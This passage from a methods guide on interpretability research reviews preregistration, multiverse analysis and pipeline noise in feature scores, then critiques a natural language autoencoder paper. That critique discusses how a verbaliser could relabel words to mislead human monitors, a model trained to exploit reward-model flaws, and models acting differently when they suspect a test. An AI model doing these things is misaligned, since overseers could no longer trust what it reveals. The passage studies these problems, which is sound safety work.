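Many researchers object that their best ideas come from looking at the data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept this and do not ask anyone to preregister exploratory work. In Søgaard and colleagues' paper, which is written as a dialogue, one speaker worries that if reviewers come to treat preregistration as a sign of quality, supervisors will steer students towards safe hypotheses. The available evidence is mildly reassuring. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The researchers rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. But they could only rate studies that somebody had decided to run, so their ratings cannot show whether preregistration discourages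 riskier projects. Interpretability would lose a lot if people stopped exploring models, and conferences should accept work that calls itself exploratory.

The objection that experiments are quick to rerun is harder to answer. The natural deadline for a clinical trial's plan is the day the first patient joins. But an interpretability team can run the whole test in an afternoon and file the plan after seeing that it works. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates examining ten soldiers, dropping the hypothesis that fails and preregistering the one that succeeds. A time stamp doesn't help here, because it records only when the plan was filed, not whether the test had already been run.

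The best defence is to test on data that did not exist when the team filed the plan. For a feature that responds to a particular kind of text, the team can use news articles published in the following month. The dialogue's sceptic replies that this would allow only one preregistered study per dataset, and that few papers in language processing introduce a new one. Needing new data for each study is a real limitation when experts have to label the data by hand, but a minor one when a model can produce thousands of new answers overnight.

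Plans can also be too vague to rule anything out. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, had pairs of coders read 106 psychology plans. The coders agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses a plan contained. Plans written on a form with 26 detailed questions restricted researchers' choices more than plans written on a nearly blank form, though neither form closed every loophole. Bakker and colleagues want plans to be specific (covering every stage), precise (open to one reading) and exhaustive (excluding anything not listed). A plan consisting only of "We will measure whether the feature fires on lies" would meet none of these criteria.

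Authors depart even from clear plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles and found that more than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis. More than half also added one, though the paper found no good evidence that the added hypotheses were more often significant. According to van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, psychologists depart from their plans mostly in how they collect data, which statistical model they use and which participants they exclude.

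Interpretability researchers can avoid much of this vagueness by registering the analysis code, because a script will not run unless it specifies a layer, a threshold and an exclusion rule. The team can check that the script works by running it on exploration data with shuffled labels, which reveals nothing about the answer. If the team cannot choose between two reasonable thresholds, it can register both, or register a full multiverse analysis. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) brought this method to machine learning.

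### Sealed test data

The surest way to stop authors from looking at the test data early is to give it to someone else. Hofman and colleagues describe how machine learning competitions do this: an organiser publishes the training data, keeps the answers to the test cases secret and scores the predictions that teams send in. Authors can also seal data from themselves. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompting, kept its test rows closed until its plan was final. But readers then have to trust the authors, who have the most to gain from looking early.

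For the deception feature, an outside group could write the 5,000 prompts and keep them. The team would send in the feature's number, the threshold and its code. The group would run the model, have its own raters label the answers and return one score. It would also publish the score whatever the result, since a private time stamp does not guarantee publication.

Repeated attempts would weaken a sealed test, because a team that submits fifty features and sees fifty scores can pick the features that score best without ever reading the prompts. The organiser should limit each team to one or two attempts per claim, publish how many it made, and replace the prompts regularly. If the model is private, an outside group cannot read the activations unless the company lets it, and if the group sends its prompts to the company's servers, the company can see them. The group could run the test on a machine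 that neither side controls alone, or use each set of prompts once and then publish it.

This is too much work for an ordinary paper about a curious feature, for which a public plan and fresh text are enough. It makes more sense when a company says its deception detector works and wants others to rely on it. In that case the outside group should also decide what counts as a lie, since a company that writes the definition can still choose one that suits its detector.

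## Multiverse analysis: reporting every reasonable way of running the test

A preregistered plan commits researchers to one way of running a test, but another way might have been just as reasonable and given a different answer. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run the test in every reasonable way and report all the results. Each combination of analysis choices is called a "universe" or "specification".

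Results often depend on such choices. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, cite a study in which independent analysts used the original data to reanalyse 100 published social science findings, each finding at least five times. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

### From psychology to machine learning

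Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method by reanalyzing a paper on fertility and women's religious and political views. Among the 275 women in the paper's first study, those at a fertile point in their menstrual cycle were less religious if they were single and more religious if they were in a relationship (p = 0.012). The original team had to decide which days count as fertile, how to predict a woman's next period, who counts as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. Steegen et al. listed alternatives for each decision, mostly from the same researchers' other papers. This gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 combined incompatible choices. Only seven of the remaining 120 (6%) gave a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

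The second study, of 502 women, allowed 210 combinations. For four of its five outcomes, between 42% and 57% of the combinations gave a significant result. Much of the disagreement came from how to classify women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner". On social attitudes, the effect was almost always significant if these women counted as single and never if they counted as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. recommend "deflating" a multiverse by removing the causes of ambiguity. For example, a clearer survey question would have cut the 120 combinations in the first study to 40.

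Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Specification Curve*. Researchers list every specification that is justified, statistically valid and not redundant. They then plot the results from lowest to highest, with a panel underneath that shows which choices produced each one, so readers can see whether, for example, all the high results share one exclusion rule. They also test the whole curve at once by estimating how often data with no real effect would give a set of results this strong. An interpretability team could do this by shuffling its labels and rerunning every specification. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide for researchers in many fields, suggest "multiverse analysis" as the umbrella term for all such methods.

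Bell and colleagues, who brought the method to machine learning in 2022, used it to settle a dispute about two ways of training neural networks. One team had reported that a standard method, SGD with momentum, gave better results than a popular newer one, Adam. Two other teams found that the advantage disappeared when they tuned a minor setting of Adam called epsilon. Bell and colleagues compared the methods on an image classifier at 96 combinations of epsilon and the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each update. They used a statistical model to estimate the results in between. SGD did better over a broad middle range of learning rates, and Adam did better outside it. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the gap between the methods and epsilon almost none, so a team could honestly report that either method was better, depending on the learning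 rate it used.

Bell et al. see multiverse analysis as a complement to preregistration, because a preregistered plan commits researchers to one analysis and leaves the others unexplored. Steegen et al. point out that an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary when researchers make it in advance. In the sample plan for a deception feature, registering tests at thresholds of 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 would have shown readers whether the result depended on choosing 3.0.

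### How much of a score comes from the pipeline

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in July 2026, is the closest thing to a multiverse analysis of autointerpretability scores. The researchers wanted to know whether these scores are stable enough to compare SAEs from different papers. They used two models, the small Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about fifty times larger. They scored features with four metrics (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) and varied four choices in the pipeline:

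- **Corpus:** the Pile (the general text collection on which they or others had trained the SAEs), C4 (web text), Wikipedia, or GitHub code
- **Draw:** five random sets of 10 passages, each taken from the 100 that activate a feature most
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini as the model that writes the description
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases

For comparison, they also scored three SAE architectures with the rest of the pipeline fixed. They then modelled each score as an overall mean plus separate contributions from the feature, the architecture and each pipeline choice, and estimated how much each contribution varies. The table gives these estimates as percentages.

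| Model and metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
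| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The pipeline choices together far outweighed architecture on every metric in both models. Each of the four choices also outweighed architecture individually, except for detection on Apertus. The random draw alone accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia according to the paper's main text, but 50% (95% confidence interval 46% to 54%) according to its full table, and architecture is a minor factor by either figure.

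Each cell gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus. The percentages in each row add up to about 100 even though the table omits differences between features, which the paper's formula includes. They therefore show how the five sources compare, but not how much of a feature's score is noise. The ICC, the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features, is a better guide to that.

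| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The researchers call an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.75 or more good and anything below 0.5 poor. Rewording a description hardly affects simulation or detection scores, but a new draw makes every metric unreliable. Fuzzing has a poor ICC in every case. Its scores change even when the description keeps its meaning, so they partly measure the wording.

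A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature for source code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the researchers also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

For one Pythia feature, the explainer gave nearly the same description about algebraic equations and variable assignments in all five draws, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The researchers conclude that the noise comes from the passages used for scoring, and that checking whether descriptions agree will not reveal it.

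The results for draws also contain a pattern that luck is unlikely to explain. On Pythia, the average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Each is an average over roughly 240 features, so if every feature had its own random passages, the luck would mostly cancel out and the five averages would be close together. Apertus, a different model with different features, had nearly the same averages in the same order: 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something about each draw seems to have affected all the features alike. The code may have reused the same random seed for every feature, and so picked passages of the same rank for all of them. If so, the study overstates how much luck in sampling passages changes the scores.

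### Whether the same features come out on top

Rankings are less vulnerable to this problem, because a shift that affects all features equally does not change their order. To compare rankings, the researchers list the *k* highest-scoring features in each of two runs and calculate the Jaccard index:

*J* = features on both lists / features on at least one list

Two random lists would also overlap a little. With *N* features to choose from, the researchers put the *J* expected by chance at *k* / (2*N* − *k*). They call the ratio of the observed *J* to this value the lift. A lift of 1 means that the two lists overlap no more than random ones would.

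Suppose a team scores 200 features twice and lists the top ten each time. If two features are on both lists, the lists contain 18 different features, so *J* = 2/18, or 0.11. The chance value is 10/390, or 0.026, which makes the lift 4.3. One shared feature would give a lift of 2.1, and identical lists would give 39.

In the study, the top-ten lift between draws was about 0.8 for simulation, 2.1 for detection and 1.7 for purity on Pythia, and 1.0, 1.0 and 2.2 on Apertus. A lift of 0.8 means that at most about a third of the pairs of draws shared any top features. Each detection score also depends on only 20 passages and moves in steps of 0.05, so many features tie for the last places on the list. Fuzzing had higher lifts of 6.2 and 4.5, or two to three shared features out of ten. When only the wording changed, the lift for detection was about 43, or nine shared features out of ten.

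An author who displays the ten most interpretable features from one draw would therefore probably display a mostly different ten from another draw. Averages can hide this instability, as with detection on Pythia, where the average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws.

The pipeline also determines which features get a score at all. The ten-passage rule removed 51% of active features on Apertus, leaving 130 of 264, and 45% on Pythia.

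### The Stability Check and the reporting checklist

The researchers propose a Stability Check to run before interpreting a score. Authors repeat the evaluation several times while varying one factor, preferably the random draw because it is the easiest to repeat. The ICC should then be at least 0.5 and the top-*k* Jaccard lift at least 2. Passing both tests is a minimum condition for comparing scores and does not show that the scores measure interpretability.

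All four metrics fail the ICC test on both of the study's own models when draws are the factor. The lift test is easy to pass. In the example with 200 features, a team would pass with one shared feature out of ten, so authors should also report the number of shared features.

The study's Minimum Reporting Checklist has five fields:

- **Corpus:** its name, size and domain
- **Sampling:** the number of activating examples and how the authors selected them
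- **Draws:** the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one
- **Explainer:** the name and version of the model
- **Stability:** the ICC, the top-*k* Jaccard lift, or both

The list omits the model that scores the descriptions. The researchers used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so they didn't test the effect of changing it, but they cite earlier work in which the choice of scorer changed the scores. Authors should therefore name the scorer too.

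The researchers also studied only one layer of each model and between 100 and 267 features per condition. They call their variance estimates approximate because they did not test every combination of choices. They do not claim that the results apply to other scorers, layers or SAE architectures. They mainly warn about comparisons between papers. A team that scores two SAEs with the same corpus, draws and models removes much of the pipeline variation from the comparison, but its result may hold only for that pipeline.

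### A full multiverse of 480 specifications

Because the study changed one choice at a time, it cannot show how the choices interact. Perhaps the explainer matters little on web text but a great deal on code. To find out, a team would have to run every combination. With three wordings of each description, that makes

4 corpora × 5 draws × 2 explainers × 3 wordings × 4 metrics = 480 specifications

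Suppose a team claims that its new SAE is easier to interpret than an older one. In every specification, the team subtracts the old SAE's average score from the new one's. The table below shows invented results. Each cell covers the 30 combinations of draw, explainer and wording for one corpus and one metric. It gives the average difference, followed in brackets by how many of the 30 favoured the new SAE.

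| Corpus | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | +0.02 (18) | +0.04 (30) | 0.00 (15) | +0.01 (18) |
| C4 | +0.01 (17) | +0.04 (30) | 0.00 (16) | 0.00 (16) |
| Wikipedia | +0.01 (16) | +0.03 (30) | 0.00 (14) | +0.01 (17) |
| GitHub code | −0.01 (14) | −0.01 (12) | 0.00 (15) | 0.00 (14) |

The new SAE does better on detection for all three collections of mostly ordinary text, whichever draw, explainer and wording the team uses. It has no such advantage on code or on the other three metrics. The team can therefore claim that descriptions of the new SAE's features are slightly better at picking out activating passages in ordinary text, but not that the new SAE is more interpretable in general. If the team had been free to report only one specification, it might have chosen a simulation score from a lucky draw that put the new SAE ahead by 0.20, and a rival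 might have found one that put it behind by 0.17.

The table averages over random samples of passages and over wordings because the claim is not about any particular sample or wording. The choice of explainer is also arbitrary here, but it would not be if a company published its SAE with labels from one particular model. The claim would then be about those labels, and results from another explainer would be irrelevant.

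Results from different corpora and metrics should be kept in separate cells. A different corpus can change the question from whether the features are interpretable in prose to whether they are interpretable in code. The metrics measure different things on different scales, so averaging a correlation with an AUROC would give a meaningless number. Nettle gives the general rule in *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy* that every specification in a specification curve must test the same research question. By that rule, the team has 16 small multiverses and should report the average, lowest and highest results for each.

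Although 292 of the 480 specifications (61%) favour the new SAE, the team should not summarise the table with that percentage, because adding another collection of web text would probably raise it without adding much new information. Thirty agreeing results are not 30 independent confirmations, since they all use the same two SAEs and the same sample of features. The team still needs a margin of error for that sample, which it can get by resampling the features and recalculating the averages.

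### Objections

A multiverse can make a real effect look weak if it includes bad options. Suppose all 120 specifications for one metric favour the new SAE. A critic adds 240 more that use a scorer too weak to follow the instructions, and half of those favour the new SAE by chance. The share of specifications favouring the new SAE falls from 100% to 67%, although the SAE has not changed. Nettle therefore sees no interest in showing that there is no effect under hundreds of unreasonable specifications.

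In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) ask what it means for options to be arbitrary rather than for one of them to be justified. The question matters for interpretability because some common practices are worse than others. For example, a team that wants to know how well a label fits a whole feature should not treat testing it only on the strongest activations as an equally good option. Steegen et al. agree that if one choice is clearly the most appropriate, variation across the alternatives is uninformative.

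*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can still be selective about which specifications they include in a multiverse, and proposes asking a wider group of people for the options. Bell and colleagues reply that choosing a range for a setting is more principled than choosing a single value, and that declaring the range makes the authors' assumptions explicit. Critics can then add whatever is missing. An interpretability team could take its options from published papers, including rivals' papers, and register the list before running anything. Readers should still look for options missing from the whole list. For example, all 480 specifications above could use the same scorer, and none of them tests whether a feature affects the model's output.

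Time is a more practical problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, each feature in a run required one request to a language model for the description and four for the scores, and about 1,000 requests took an hour. The full multiverse would require 560 requests per feature: 40 for descriptions, 40 for rewordings and 480 for scores. For two SAEs with 250 features each, that is 280,000 requests, which would take about 12 days if the team sent them one at a time, or half a day if it sent 25 at once. Varying how the SAEs are trained would take much longer, because the team would have to train new ones.

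### Running part of the multiverse

Researchers can often learn most of what they need by running only a sample of the specifications. Bell and colleagues spent about $775 on computing for their whole project, because they used a statistical model to choose the most informative settings to test and to estimate the results for the rest. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (Liu, Althoff and Heer, 2023) tested simpler methods on artificial and real multiverses. One method, round robin, goes through every option of every decision in turn and picks a random specification that includes it, so no option goes untested for long. On average, a sample of about 20% of the specifications was enough to estimate accurately how sensitive the results were to each decision.

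For the invented SAE comparison, a 20% sample would be 24 of the 120 combinations of corpus, draw, explainer and wording, each scored with all four metrics. That gives 96 specifications and cuts the time from 12 days to about three. But if only one of the 120 combinations goes badly wrong, a random sample of 24 has an 80% chance of missing it.

Liu and colleagues also built a dashboard that shows the estimates while the analysis runs, so researchers can stop early, fix errors and start again. This saves time, but it also lets them stop when the result looks good. They can prevent this by registering the sample size and random seed in advance. Removing poor-quality specifications after a run carries a similar risk. Researchers should base the rule for removing them on errors or model fit, and write it down before they see which results it would remove.

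### Finding the decisions that matter

A long list of results shows that a finding is fragile but not which decision makes it fragile. Many researchers fit a regression that predicts the result from the decisions, and treat the decisions with large coefficients as important. Rewolinski and colleagues show that this can mislead, and in October 2026 they proposed an alternative called DECIDE, which works directly from the results.

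To measure a decision's importance, DECIDE takes specifications that are identical except for that decision. It calculates how much their results vary, and then averages this over all the combinations of the other choices. In the standard version,

total importance = average over the other choices of (variance across this decision's options)

Reversing the order gives the main effect:

main effect = variance across this decision's options of (average over the other choices)

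The gap between the two is the part of the decision's influence that depends on other decisions.

In one of the paper's examples, a model's accuracy depends on three decisions with two options each. Changing either of the first two always moves accuracy by 5 points, but whether it rises or falls depends on the other of the two. Changing the third always moves accuracy by 4 points in the same direction. A regression without interaction terms gives the first two no importance, because their increases and decreases cancel out. DECIDE gives each of them 0.025² = 0.000625 and the third 0.02² = 0.0004, correctly ranking the first two above the third.

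The same thing happens with real data. Rewolinski and colleagues reanalysed 1,728 specifications from a dispute over whether hurricanes with feminine names are deadlier. Of the seven decisions, whether to use the logarithm of the damage ranked third in total importance, but its main effect was only 0.1% of that total, so a method that measures only main effects would miss its importance. DECIDE's rankings also changed less than those from regression when the researchers fixed one decision at a time. A more flexible existing method, based on random forests, was almost as stable, so DECIDE's advantage in stability is mainly over simple regression.

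Researchers can also use DECIDE to look for the worst case, by replacing the variance with the range and the average with the maximum. In a simulation with 4,096 specifications, one decision reduced accuracy by 30 points, but only when six others had particular settings. It ranked last of the twelve decisions under the average version and first under the worst-case version. The worst-case version suits a deception detector better, because auditors need to know about any combination of settings that makes it fail, however rare.

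For the 480 specifications, DECIDE could show whether the explainer matters more on code than on prose, and it could also reveal errors in the pipeline. If the draws are independent, one feature's third draw is unrelated to another's, so the main effect of the draw on average scores should be close to zero. A large main effect, like the one implied by the swings in average simulation scores in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, would be a reason to check the sampling code.

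DECIDE ranks only the decisions that researchers include in the multiverse, and it needs the result of every specification. Rewolinski and colleagues leave estimating its scores from a sample of specifications to future work. A team that can run only 96 of the 480 specifications can instead use the sensitivity measure that Liu and colleagues recommend, which compares the distributions of results under each option.

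## The standards applied to a tool that describes activations in words

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic released a tool that describes a model's activations in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the method and tests it on Claude models, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announces it to the public. Anyone can read the tool's output, so careful reporting matters more than it does for a list of SAE features that only specialists would look at. The paper discloses far more than most papers do, and it reports many of the weaknesses discussed below.

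### From numbers to words and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation *h* in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description *z* of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only *z* and outputs a guess *ĥ* at the original activation. Training minimises the average of

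‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *z* = verbaliser(*h*) and *ĥ* = reconstructor(*z*)

Researchers report the result as FVE, as they do for SAEs. The description must be shorter than 500 tokens.

The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression, and the verbaliser with reinforcement learning. A description gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's estimate is to *h*.

Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text that broke off at a random point and asked which features a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with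 a penalty to keep the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier style. Opus saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about the activations. The team writes that its prompt "leads the witness", which introduces unknown biases that it did not study carefully.

Nothing in the reward requires a true description, and the team points out that nothing even requires a readable one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this. Suppose a verbaliser swaps the words "rewarded" and "punished" in everything it writes, and its reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If σ stands for the swap, then

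reconstructor(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = reconstructor(*z*)

The reconstructions and the FVE stay the same, but a person now reads the opposite of what the original description said. The proof covers any consistent relabelling, so no FVE, however high, can guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. The proof does not show that real NLAs relabel words, and the warm start and style penalty make a wholesale swap unlikely. Smaller falsehoods are more of a concern, because training does not penalise the verbaliser for them if the reconstruction stays as good.

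### Four case studies

The paper's main evidence for ordinary readers is a set of case studies, each with a check that does not depend on the descriptions.

| Case | What the descriptions suggested | Check | Weakness the team discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rhyming couplet | At the end of the first line, Opus 4.6 already plans to rhyme with "rabbit". | Steering the model towards "mouse" | The steering worked about half the time. |
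| Replies in the wrong language | The model took users who wrote in English for native speakers of Russian or another language. | A search of the training data, which turned up translated prompts with untranslated replies | Some specific statements in the descriptions were false. |
| A rigged calculation tool | The model had already worked out 491 and ignored the tool's answer of 492. | An attribution graph | The descriptions invented details. |
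| A reward for even numbers | Asked for an odd number, the model knew that even ones earned a reward. | Steering, with a random direction as a control | The behaviour is brittle and appears not to replicate on the public version of the model. |

For the couplet, the researchers changed every "rabbit" in a description to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", but some of its new lines were garbled. Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might just have made that word more likely. The even-number experiment avoids this problem, because the team changed only "reward" to "penalty" and the model's answers shifted from even to odd.

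The wrong-language case is the most convincing because the researchers looked for the cause that the descriptions suggested and found faulty data, which exists independently of the tool.

The paper does not report how many transcripts the researchers read with the tool, how many explanations the tool suggested, or how many of those were wrong. Without these counts, a safety team can't tell how often the tool would give it a useful lead. Two of the cases come from the safety audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. The team presents the set as a way to familiarise readers with the method, which is a fair use of examples, and the paper calls its extracts "curated".

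### False statements and known answers

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For the couplet, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split descriptions into claims and check each against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly constant throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

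Deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. These tests cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. People use the tool to learn about the model's reasoning, and its claims about that might be more accurate or less accurate than its claims about the input.

The team also built five evaluations in which it knew what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that the model could infer from context. Scores rose during training on all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 tool improved from 83% to 86%. The team adds that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so the evaluations are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that an NLA is needed. The paper would be stronger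 if it also reported that language model's scores.

Another test checked whether the two models were exchanging information through a code hidden from human readers. If they were, paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French should make the reconstruction much worse. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but a code that consistently gives words false meanings could survive paraphrase.

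### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the tool is useful by running an automated version of the blind auditing game with the hidden chocolate preference. An AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, and won if it identified that underlying cause. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

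This is the best kind of evidence in the paper, because it compares the methods an investigator (here, an agent) could use on a task with a known answer. Still, about six out of seven investigations with the tool failed, and the tool did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. When agents could search the part of the training data that described the reward-model flaws, search alone worked well and the tool added nothing.

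The team discloses three design choices that affect how far the result applies elsewhere, one of which is the layer. Its other experiments used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, but here it chose one just before the midpoint, where earlier research on the same planted objective had found a relevant feature. NLAs trained at the later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such research to guide the choice, so the win rate at a layer chosen without it would be more informative. The comparison with SAEs is still fair, since the team trained the SAEs at the same layer as the NLAs.

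The verbaliser's descriptions may also come from its own knowledge. It began as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on synthetic documents about the reward-model flaws. When it writes "known reward model biases", it may be drawing on the activation or on its own weights. The distinction matters a great deal for the claim that the tool reads the target's thoughts, though not much to an auditor who only wants to find the problem. Starting the verbaliser from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two sources.

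The third is the grader, a language model used to judge whether a report has identified the cause. The team found that an earlier version gave too little credit to evidence from model internals, so it added a clause to correct this. Two authors graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the instructions until the grader's results matched theirs, then froze the grader and applied it to every run. The change may well be right, since the old grader was written for investigations that relied on training data. But it also favours the kind of tool the paper introduces, and readers can't tell how much of the gap between 3% and 12% depends on it. Publishing the win rates under both graders would show this and require no new investigations.

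### Counting transcripts that mention a test

The paper's most widely quoted result concerns evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. Models sometimes state this suspicion, but they might also have it without stating it.

Running an NLA on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, so the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A language model then judged whether the NLA's description of the activation at each token referred to a test. If any description did, the transcript counted as "aware".

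This rule magnifies small error rates. If each description has a probability *p* of being a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the share of innocent transcripts that the rule flags is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

| False alarms per token | Transcripts flagged if one token is enough | Transcripts flagged if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 39% | 9% |

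An error rate of one token in a hundred would be excellent for most purposes, but here it would cause more than a third of transcripts without awareness to be counted as showing it. Real errors probably cluster in transcripts on certain topics, such as exams. At the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer transcripts are flagged, so the table shows the worst case.

The team's check on the judge cannot rule this problem out. Two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%. Even if they had found no false alarms in 186 descriptions that should not have been flagged, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.6%. The check also covers only the judge. If the verbaliser invents a reference to a benchmark, the check will miss the error, because the judge and the authors will correctly agree that the description mentions one.

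The best protection is a set of transcripts from real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from their company's internal use of Claude Code, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. They treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor and report that 10 of 16 evaluations exceed 5%, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test. But the 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 50 runs from roughly 1% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate of 7% could be above or below the noise. Leaving out the two flagged conversations because their subject explains them gives 0 of 48, which is still compatible with a rate of about 7%. Even 500 transcripts with the same 4% rate would give an interval of about 3% to 6%.

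Anthropic's larger results are safer because both are above the top of the interval. They are 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems. Anthropic also reports a rate below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. If that figure comes from the same 50-token rule, the false-alarm rate on such conversations is below about 0.02% per token, again assuming independence. This is strong evidence that the tool doesn't mention tests at random, but weaker evidence about material that resembles a test, such as a chemistry question with four options.

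A positive result may not show that the model was aware of being tested. One of the paper's examples of such awareness is a description that mentions a "GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known science benchmark. The model may have recognised the style of the question without believing that anyone was testing it.

The team addresses this by changing conditions that should affect the belief. When the team steered the model towards or away from awareness, the measured rate moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations it tried. When it rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, the rate stayed the same or fell, although several of the changes were within noise. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that an internal state representing artificial-looking text would respond to these changes in the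 same way. They are right that the experiments can't distinguish such a state from the belief. But the experiments do show that the measure tracks something in the model that differs between tests and real use, which is already useful.

The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model openly said it suspected a test. The measure covers only fifty tokens of a response thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the open statement did not mention a test.

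Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and say that the measure should be used only to compare conditions. As a small multiverse analysis, they could also report the share of individual tokens flagged and the results for stricter rules, such as two or five tokens out of 50. The token rate could be much lower than the transcript rate. If mentions of a test were spread evenly, flagging only 0.6% of tokens would produce a transcript rate of 26%.

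### The paper's wording and the announcement's

Anthropic writes in the announcement that the descriptions can be wrong, calls this the most important limitation, and describes the auditing game as a toy. But the strongest wording comes before these caveats and is easier to remember.

| Subject | In the paper | In the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool produces | Text that reads as "plausible interpretations of model internals" | "Claude's thoughts", turned into text |
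| How to read it | For recurring themes, with other methods as a check | The method "does speak for itself", though the same advice about themes comes near the end |
| The evaluation-awareness rate | A relative measure that does not show how often the model believes it is in a test | An indication that Claude "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems" |

The last row shows the most serious discrepancy, because the announcement presents the number in the way the paper warns against. A version that fits the evidence would be "On 26% of problems, at least one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test."

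The paper contributes to the impression that the tool reveals a model's true thoughts, although Šekrst and Geld call it careful and blame the announcement. One of its section titles is "NLAs can detect unverbalized evaluation awareness", and its authors write of the even-number case that the descriptions "show the model knows even numbers are rewarded". A reader who looks only at headings and summaries would get much the same impression from the paper as from the announcement.

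### What other researchers found

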